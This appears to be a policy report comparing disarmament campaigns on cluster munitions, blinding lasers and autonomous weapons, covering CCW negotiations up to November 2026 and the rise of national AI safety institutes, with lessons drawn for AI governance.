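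Norway announced a moratorium on its own cluster munitions in the same month as the Belgian ban. That summer Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah, and the unexploded ones gave campaigners new evidence of the harm these weapons cause. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, supporters of new rules asked for negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, and opponents including the United States and Russia blocked them. On the closing day Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW.

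In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and Austria announced a national moratorium. The Oslo process continued through conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and Belgium hosted a regional meeting. On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons and took effect in August 2010.

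The Belgian ban probably did little to bring about the Oslo process. Norway acted at almost the same time, too soon to have drawn on Belgium's experience, and the war in Lebanon and the refusal in Geneva better explain the timing. The organisers could also copy the landmine treaty, which many of them had worked on. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, argue that successive disarmament campaigns draw on the same NGOs and on a small group of professionals who move between them, because keeping a coalition going takes fewer resources than building one. The treaties of 1997 and 2008 are therefore not independent successes, and AI campaigners cannot assume that a method that worked twice for one network would work for theirs.

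The United States stayed out of the Oslo process but still tried to shape the text. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), published by the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the campaign, describes more than 400 leaked American diplomatic cables that record numerous attempts to influence other governments, particularly over joint military operations. Several states raised the same concern in the talks, and the negotiators added Article 21, which lets members take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. The American delegation had asked for exceptions in person at the 1997 landmine talks and got none, but in 2008 American allies with a similar interest were inside the talks and secured this one.

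The CCW returned to the subject and in 2011 considered a protocol that would have permitted some cluster munitions. This time supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block it.

### Belgium's ban on investment

In March 2007, more than a year before the Dublin conference, Belgium became the first country to ban investment in producers of cluster munitions. The law forbids anyone to finance a company, Belgian or foreign, that makes, uses, repairs, sells, distributes, imports, exports, stores or transports anti-personnel mines or submunitions. Financing means giving credit or bank guarantees, or buying the company's shares or bonds on one's own account. Lenders must end existing loans as far as their contracts allow. Offenders face one month to five years in prison, a fine of €100 to €25,000, or both.

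*Countries' best practices* (2018), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes large gaps in the law. Index funds may hold shares in cluster munition producers because they only follow a market index. A bank may also finance a particular project of a producer if the company confirms in writing that the project has nothing to do with the banned weapons. PAX objects that the company can then move money between projects. The words "own account" also seem to exempt shares that a bank buys for its clients.

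The government was supposed to publish a list of the producers by 1 May 2008. It had apparently still not done so in late 2016, according to the Law Library of Congress's *Laws Prohibiting Investments in Controversial Weapons* (2016), and PAX found no list in 2018. The finance minister told the Senate in 2008 that the law applied without one. This is doubtful, because the law defines financing by reference to companies on the list, and without it a bank has to guess which companies to avoid. PAX and a Belgian partner, both NGOs, took over the job the law gave to the state and have published their own list of producers and their investors since 2009.

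The Cluster Munition Coalition counts ten other countries that have passed investment bans: Ireland in 2008, Luxembourg and New Zealand in 2009, Samoa in 2012, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2013, Saint Kitts and Nevis in 2014, Spain in 2015 and Italy in 2021. The treaty's background paper, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), puts the total at twelve. Luxembourg and Switzerland manage a great deal of foreign money, but the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan have no such law.

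It is hard to say how much of this spread began in Belgium. The European Parliament had called on member states to disinvest as early as 2005, according to Cluster Munition Coalition (2011), so Belgium and its European followers had a common source. Ireland's Act does not look like a copy of Belgium's. It covers only public money and requires whoever invests it to avoid munitions companies or sell the holding. Before the Act, Ireland's state pension fund had already announced that it would withdraw €27 million from six producers at the government's request.

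Belgium had a clearer influence on how governments read the treaty. The text does not mention investment, but it forbids members to "assist" anyone in a banned activity, and Belgium urged other members to treat finance as assistance. At least 38 members and signatories have since said they read it that way. Germany, Japan and Sweden say the treaty does not cover investment. Belgium's own law was already in force, which made the broad reading look practicable, but NGOs were also lobbying for the same reading.

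Many financial institutions went further than their governments. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) listed 110 with a policy against financing producers, including HSBC, Royal Bank of Canada and Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank whose government thinks the treaty does not require such a policy. It also listed 88 institutions that still invested in seven producers. Only seven of the 88 had their headquarters in a member state, probably in part because of the treaty and the national laws. But the seven producers were in Brazil, India, China and South Korea, which were not members, and local banks would have been the most likely investors anyway.

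### Why Textron stopped

The most prominent producer to leave the business was Textron, an American conglomerate. On 30 August 2016 it announced that it would stop making the CBU-105, a cluster bomb for use against vehicles. In a filing with the US financial regulator, Textron cited "reduced orders" and difficulty in getting official approval in the "current political environment", according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*.

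Lack of demand explains most of this. The US Air Force had been the main customer, and the United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007. That left Textron with exports, and in May 2016 the White House blocked a shipment to Saudi Arabia after Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had documented Saudi-led forces using the CBU-105 in several parts of Yemen. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to suspend such transfers by law, by 216 votes to 204 (Human Rights Watch, *Statement during Open Society Foundations Event End US Cluster Bombs*, 2016).

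American export rules had given the campaigners a standard for judging the weapons and their use. When the US Department of Defense notified Congress of a CBU-105 sale to Saudi Arabia, it promised that no more than one percent of the submunitions would fail to explode. Saudi Arabia would also have to agree not to use the weapons where civilians were known to be present. Before the White House acted, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) asked the United States to investigate whether the use in Yemen had broken American law. Keck and Sikkink would call this accountability politics, and here it relied on the domestic rules of a state that had rejected the treaty.

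Finance played a smaller part. In *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, the PAX-led disinvestment campaign Stop Explosive Investments quotes a financial analyst who said that many investors, particularly European ones, had excluded Textron. But by the campaign's own figures, 49 financial institutions had about $12.4 billion invested in the company in 2016, so it can hardly have been short of capital. Beenes and Uiterwaal claim only that pressure from the financial sector was "at least partly" responsible.

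Their totals also make disinvestment look more effective than it was. Investment in the listed producers fell from $31 billion in the 2017 edition of their report to $8.7 billion in the 2018 edition, but they acknowledge that this was largely because they had taken two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, off the list. Orbital ATK had made a rocket motor solely for Textron's weapon, so its exit may simply have followed from Textron's.

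The evidence that investors had influence is better in Singapore, which has not joined the treaty. Its only producer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, stopped in 2015. The company's president wrote to PAX that this was partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about cluster munitions. PAX was campaigning for disinvestment, so he may have told it what it wanted to hear. The letter is still unusually direct evidence, because the company itself named investors as a reason. Israel's Elbit Systems, which took over that country's last producer in 2018, also ended production.

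These companies sold many other products, so they could drop one weapon at little cost. A frontier AI developer would lose its main business if it stopped building frontier models, and investors are unlikely to ask for that. Investors might get a developer to accept a condition that does less harm to its business, such as outside safety testing, especially since the biggest developers need far more outside capital than Textron did. But they would first need an agreed definition of what to avoid, and nobody has yet written one for AI as the treaty did for cluster munitions.

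Of the five treaty functions, investment bans mainly served coverage, by reaching companies in states outside the treaty. They involved no mutual commitment between governments, and NGOs did most of the checking. The gains in coverage may not last, because a company's promise does not bind its government. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's latest annual report.

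### American policy outside the treaty

The United States developed a rival norm, under which a cluster munition is acceptable if enough of its submunitions explode. The Pentagon had set a one percent failure limit for new submunitions in 2001, years before the Oslo process. In December 2007 Congress barred exports of cluster munitions that exceeded the limit, and required buyers of those that met it to promise not to use them where civilians were present. Weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the limit to American forces' own use from the end of 2018. The timing suggests that the treaty hastened this decision.

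In November 2017, the Pentagon cancelled the deadline a year before it was due. It had too few replacements, and commanders could now keep using the old weapons until new ones arrived. The Gates policy had had little effect on the armed forces for nine years because the restriction had not yet taken effect, and the Pentagon could remove the deadline without a vote in Congress because it had set the deadline itself. An AI company or ministry that promises to meet a safety standard by a later date can also cancel its deadline if nobody else has to agree.

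The export limit was set by law, and it held until Ukraine ran short of artillery shells. In July 2023 President Biden used a waiver reserved for vital national security interests to send Ukraine cluster shells from American stocks. The Pentagon said their failure rate was below 2.35 percent, which could still be more than twice the legal limit, and kept the test data secret. Older data showed a rate of 6 to 14 percent. By October 2024 the United States had announced seven transfers. The law had blocked sales for years in ordinary circumstances, but a waiver was available in the kind of emergency when the weapons were most wanted.

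American policy has since moved further from the treaty. In July 2025 a House committee voted 42 to 15 against a ban on transferring cluster munitions. In December the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against it. The US Army is also acquiring a new shell, the XM1208, which carries nine submunitions. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if they also meet conditions on weight, targeting and self-destruction. The Cluster Munition Coalition thinks the XM1208 may still fall under the ban.

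### Allied weapons on members' territory

A government can also put its obligations to allies ahead of a national ban. In August 2011 a Belgian senator asked about NATO transports of military goods through the country. The finance minister replied the next month that Belgium's commitments on banned weapons could not stop it from meeting its obligations to its allies, and that the laws "apply only to the Belgian forces". He added that customs officers did not always know exactly what a transport contained.

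In the same year the foreign ministry said the ban of 2006 prohibited the government from licensing the transit of cluster munitions. A private dealer would need such a licence, but an allied army moves its equipment under NATO rules. Belgium had thus banned the weapons for companies and its own soldiers, but the ally most likely to use them could still move them through the country. Yet Belgium is among at least 34 states that say the treaty prohibits transit. Seven others, including Britain, Canada and Japan, say it does not.

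Germany is also a member, yet from July 2023 American cluster shells stored at a depot in Miesau crossed Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine, as German journalists revealed a year later. European governments had a strong reason not to object because the shells were going to Ukraine. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with campaigners, observes that some European governments have been more tolerant of arms transfers to Ukraine than of transfers elsewhere.

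Members have had more success against foreign companies. At an arms fair in Paris in June 2024, a South Korean exhibitor displayed submunitions, although French law punishes any encouragement of the trade with up to ten years in prison. Amnesty International alerted the organisers, who removed the display. Members' allies have also complied when it was easy. The United States took its cluster munitions out of Norway and Britain in 2010, when neither country expected a war nearby.

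A further test is coming in Bulgaria, a treaty member that has had its own law against cluster munitions since 2015. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, some of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria would find it harder to argue that its law does not apply to these companies than to an allied army.

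### Lithuania's withdrawal

On 6 September 2024 Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the convention, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first country to do so. It had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, and it left to be free to acquire them. In its notice, Lithuania said that Russia was using them widely in Ukraine and that it needed a full range of defensive weapons. It also complained that no other state in the region had signed after it did. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had all stayed out. Soon after leaving the convention, Lithuania and four other countries also left the Mine Ban Treaty.

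That complaint is about a lack of mutual commitment, since the convention bound Lithuania but neither the neighbours it would fight alongside nor the country it feared. At least 47 states expressed regret or concern, but Lithuania did not change its decision. A government that adopts strict AI rules while its allies and rivals do not could come under the same pressure if it came to see AI as necessary for its defence.

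Other members have complied with the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008, although someone used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Vanuatu's accession in September 2025 brought membership back to 112. But cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record. About 87 percent of these casualties were in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty.

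Lithuania had seemed committed to the convention. In 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first General Assembly resolution supporting it. But Lithuania was also one of 43 countries that considered their existing laws sufficient and passed no dedicated law. The other 42 have stayed in the convention, but none of them borders Russia. Norway does, and it has stayed in both this convention and the landmine treaty. It has had a dedicated law on cluster munitions since 2008, but it also led the negotiations, and its commitment to the convention may explain both the law and why it stayed.

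## Autonomous weapons: talks that stalled again in November 2026

The campaign against autonomous weapons has worked through the CCW for much longer than the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners also have weaker national measures to cite, because most are resolutions and ministry policies rather than laws like Belgium's against mines and cluster munitions.

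The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone, a ship's gun and a missile battery could all meet this definition. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Few governments want to give up such defences. Campaigners worry more about systems that search a wide area for people or vehicles to attack.

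### Twelve years of talks

CCW members first met on the subject in May 2014, a year after a group of NGOs launched the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. The members set up the expert group in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Many states asked for treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, but Russia, the United States and a few others refused.

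In November 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had already deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Türkiye accepted the report with reservations. It said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to another UN transcript.

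Treaty supporters have meanwhile won votes in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution asking the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". That resolution passed with 163 states in favour and nine abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

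Like the landmine vote of 1996, this vote overstated support for a treaty, since a state could vote for "an instrument" and still want voluntary guidelines. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did not vote against the resolution, yet three weeks later diplomats counted all four among the opponents of binding rules. The number of countries that have said they support a binding treaty is a better measure, and the campaign counts 130. That is about two-thirds of all states, or twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point of a norm cascade, but it does not include the states whose weapons matter most.

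### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two treaty proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. A protocol is a separate set of binding rules attached to the CCW, which has five so far. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, had suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

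On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over the European Union, which attends as an observer. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported the day before that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observers speak. Delegates got around the objection by meeting informally, behind closed doors. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

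The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority of delegations had backed Schialer's stronger plan early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. At the halfway point, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

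From Thursday on, the majority gave up one part of the plan after another. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but other reports agree with it on the final wording.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
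| Start of the week | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both undecided | A protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
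| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

By two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still refused it. The Russian delegation reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to the word "negotiate". Delegates had heard that its head had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which a Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

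Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that the CCW must weigh humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. American officials have argued over the years, including in a 2018 working paper, that autonomy can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, and that a broad ban would prevent this benefit. Supporters of a treaty answer that the laws of war assume a human weighs each attack and can be held accountable for it.

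Russia seems to have objected to any process that might end in new obligations. It argued that existing law is sufficient, but a government that thinks so should have little to fear from a text that mainly restates that law, and on the last night Russia refused even to negotiate one.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel, as well as Russia, resisted binding rules. France wanted a document that was partly binding, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. Under a consensus rule, one country's open refusal is enough to block a treaty, so other doubters do not have to state their objections. If Russia had not refused, the United States or another country might have had to block the treaty instead.

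The expert group now has until 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group can write the instrument itself instead of a list of its elements. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Any member can still block the text, its legal form or its adoption, so the members have mostly postponed their dispute for two years.

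### National policies

The United States opposes a treaty but has the most detailed national policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

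The directive does not ban any weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, although Congress has required the department to report any changes. It has not slowed American investment in autonomous weapons much, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Suppliers can set stricter limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed earlier in the year.

American policy has nevertheless had more influence abroad than most national bans. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed. The declaration resembles US rules on testing, training and senior review. It is voluntary, so it serves as a rival norm, as the one percent failure limit did for cluster munitions.

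The directive has probably influenced the CCW text as well. Campaigners and the ICRC ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British NGO Article 36 promoted from 2013. American diplomats preferred the directive's language of appropriate human judgment. By March 2026 the draft in Geneva called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. This looks like a compromise between the two. If so, a holdout state influenced the text by using its domestic rule to argue for a weaker standard.

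In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution asking the government to work for a worldwide ban on the use of killer robots, to make sure that the Belgian army never deployed them, and to help find an internationally agreed definition of them. The resolution was not a law, so it placed no duties on companies and created no offence. Belgium's 1995 Act on landmines could start from a definition that the CCW had adopted in 1980, but there was no agreed definition of killer robots in 2018, and parliament left that work to the CCW, where talks had already stalled.

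Belgium has since become one of the seven countries leading the push for a treaty, and its diplomats have complained about a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. The resolution may have strengthened their position at home, but it is very unlikely to have created the coalition, because Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in August 2018, only a month after the Belgian vote.

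Other governments have made similar promises. In November 2021, New Zealand adopted a policy of seeking an international ban, and Germany's governing parties agreed to reject lethal weapons wholly outside human control and to work to outlaw them. But the German promise was part of a coalition agreement, which lasts only as long as the coalition, and by November 2026 a different German government was content with an instrument of uncertain status.

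The European Union has a binding rule that covers only its own spending. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which has almost €8 billion to spend by 2027, bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. This is the closest measure to Belgium's investment ban, but it is narrower because an arms company can still develop such weapons with private capital or a national defence contract.

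Unlike the Belgian bans, none of these measures legally forbids a government and its companies to make or hold a defined weapon. They also supply few of the five treaty functions. The working definition comes from the CCW, no state has limited itself on condition that others do the same, and nobody outside a defence ministry can check whether the ministry follows its own policy. These measures do apply some kind of rule to the most capable military, which the treaties of 1997 and 2008 did not, but that military wrote the rule and can change it.

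The campaign is a case of the inverse boomerang. Campaigners blocked in Geneva went to national capitals and won over most governments, which returned to the forum with a common position. But the campaign did not win over Moscow or Washington, where it needed allies to change the result. Russia offers domestic groups almost no opening, while the United States has changed its position on a weapon in the CCW before.

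### Blinding lasers: how one holdout changed its position

In October 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They agreed to the ban by consensus, at the same Vienna session where they failed to agree on landmines, and before any army had used such lasers widely. The ban covers both the use and the transfer of these weapons.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject of blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on it from 1989. The United States opposed a ban. Its army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful, and it was developing several laser weapons. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of these programmes. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and said that the United States would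 support negotiations on a ban.

The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later, in words very similar to those of Perry's policy. Both allow armies to use lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs, even if these blind someone by accident. The timing and wording suggest that the American decision made agreement possible. Other governments and the ICRC had been preparing a ban for years, so the conference could settle on a text quickly once the United States, the main objector, gave in. This is close to a complete inverse boomerang, because the campaign succeeded inside a holdout state and the international forum then adopted the ban.

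The United States gave up little. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that October, but it kept the lasers it relied on most. The United States also had reason to fear blinding lasers, because a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale in 1995 and American soldiers could have been among the first victims. A similar fear could one day change American policy on cheap autonomous drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that criminals and other non-state actors can already buy or build autonomous weapons. But so far the major military powers have responded by developing more of their own.

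### Why autonomy is harder to stigmatise

In their 2020 article *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warned that the campaign against autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed if it copied earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Each of those campaigns dealt with a distinct object that people could picture, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, old or new.

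Autonomous weapons also have greater military value than mines. Commanders could do without mines, but autonomous weapons can react faster than people, and they keep working when jamming cuts the link to a pilot. Almost every branch of the armed forces would benefit, so a defence ministry gives up much more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons than by accepting one on mines.

Landmine campaigners could also show the injuries that mines caused. In 2020 autonomous weapons had no comparable group of victims, but that has begun to change. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are now deploying them there. But activists told the Associated Press of only select instances, and NPR reported that people remained in control for now, if very remotely. Unlike a mine fragment,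 which shows what kind of weapon caused an injury, the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. This makes it hard for campaigners to collect the kind of evidence that worked against mines.

Public opinion is a smaller obstacle. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Løvold cites, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and almost anyone can accept "control", but the result still suggests that governments resisting a treaty are not doing so because voters want them to.

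Rosert and Sauer proposed that campaigners ask for a duty of human control instead of trying to define a forbidden weapon. States would promise to keep people in control of the use of force, whatever system is used. An air defence gun could comply if its crew supervises it and the surroundings are predictable, while a drone that hunts for people over a city might not. The rule would not go out of date with each new system. It would also rest on the moral claim that no machine should decide to kill a person, which holds even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, made the same argument in November when she told NPR that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

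Diplomats in Geneva have adopted much of this idea in the draft text, which combines a ban on some systems with requirements for judgment and control. The breadth of the phrase "judgment and control" made it easier to agree on wording in September 2026, but it also let opponents accept the phrase while denying that it added anything, as Türkiye did. Stop Killer Robots had warned in August that the talks were concentrating on compliance with existing law and playing down human control. The campaign also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft does not contain. Such a ban would be easier to explain to the public than a duty of control and would make the weapons easier to stigmatise, though Russia and the United States would probably resist it even more.

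### Contesting the consensus rule

Rosert and Sauer also advised supporters of a treaty to contest the consensus rule instead of leaving the CCW. A separate treaty on the model of Ottawa or Oslo would probably leave out the United States, Russia and other major military powers, which do take part in the CCW. The stigma a treaty creates can restrain non-members when a weapon has limited military value, but autonomous weapons are too valuable to count on that.

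In November 2026 the majority only briefly tried to contest the consensus rule. When Russia blocked the agenda, delegates carried on informally. They spent the rest of the week trying to satisfy Russia and the United States, and finally wrote "by consensus" into the new mandate. The conference therefore did not fully test the advice, but it did show what can happen when states stay in the CCW without contesting the rule. A majority of about a hundred states gave up the treaty, the prohibitions and finally the word "negotiate".

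Members can contest the rule in theory. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the other members for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The CCW has 128 members, so 65 would be enough. According to Stop Killer Robots, which recommended this route if the conference failed, 66 members have already said they are ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text.

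That margin is a single state, and some of the 66 may have meant negotiations by consensus that included the major powers. Article 8 also says that states shall adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". They adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it can veto a protocol even though it cannot veto convening the conference. To adopt a protocol over Russia's objection, the majority would have to reject that reading and vote.

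Russia and the United States might then refuse to sign the protocol, or stay away. That would leave a treaty without them, much as if the majority had left the CCW. Staying in the CCW would still offer a legal framework, a draft that all its members have worked on, and perhaps a better chance that China or India would attend. These advantages are real but smaller than the one Rosert and Sauer hoped for, which was rules that cover the major powers.

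In its August briefing, the campaign called the choice of procedure less important than starting negotiations, and it argued that states which still value international law should go ahead if others refuse. It argued that a treaty with many members would set a standard for everyone, and that waiting for the last objector gives armies time to acquire the weapons. CCW members last adopted a protocol in 2003, which supports the campaign's impatience.

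The campaign has not shown that a treaty without the major powers would protect the states most likely to face those powers' weapons. A country that borders Russia would have to renounce systems that Russian forces could still use against it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty over a similar imbalance, and the same concern may explain why some European governments that want rules did not insist on binding ones.

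The General Assembly is another possible forum. It held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and it can start treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, which no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Three days after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the subject to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also have vetoes. The ICRC's headline for her speech was that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

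Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW. He thought a new Oslo process would depend on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything and, if they do not, whether the majority has the will to move. Norway started the Oslo process in 2006 without waiting for further talks, and it already had a moratorium on its own cluster munitions. A government that wanted to lead a breakaway process on autonomous weapons could prepare similarly by writing the duty of human control into its own law before 2028. That would also give other states a definition that a parliament and a defence ministry had already reviewed.

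## AI safety institutes: national bodies that spread without a treaty

Governments have never opened treaty negotiations on the safety of frontier AI, though they have a forum and a mandate to draft a text on autonomous weapons. Their work on frontier AI has produced declarations, a scientific panel, a UN conference and one convention, which deals mainly with human rights.

About ten governments have set up a public body to test advanced AI models and study their risks. No treaty required them to, and hardly any of them passed a law first. These AI safety institutes, some of which no longer have "safety" in their names, work together and use some of the same tools. They have also had inside access to the most capable AI companies, a level of access that no weapons treaty since 1997 has secured to the most capable armies.

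### Four summits, a UN panel and one convention

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China did not join this second agreement, which is the basis for the institutes' access to models. A scientific review commissioned at the summit and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became the International AI Safety Report.

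In Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU declared support for creating or expanding safety institutes and signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made the most specific promises of any summit when they agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back unless they could make it safer.

Later summits attracted more signatories but dealt less with safety. France devoted much of the February 2025 Paris summit to AI investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. Both countries endorsed the voluntary declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI.

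The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One, a scientific panel of 40 members, presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as a "non-negotiating format" with no new money from the UN's regular budget.

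The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Few countries have a frontier developer to regulate, so for most governments lack of access to AI is the more immediate problem. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate for a third session.

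The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has the only binding text. Its AI convention requires members to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

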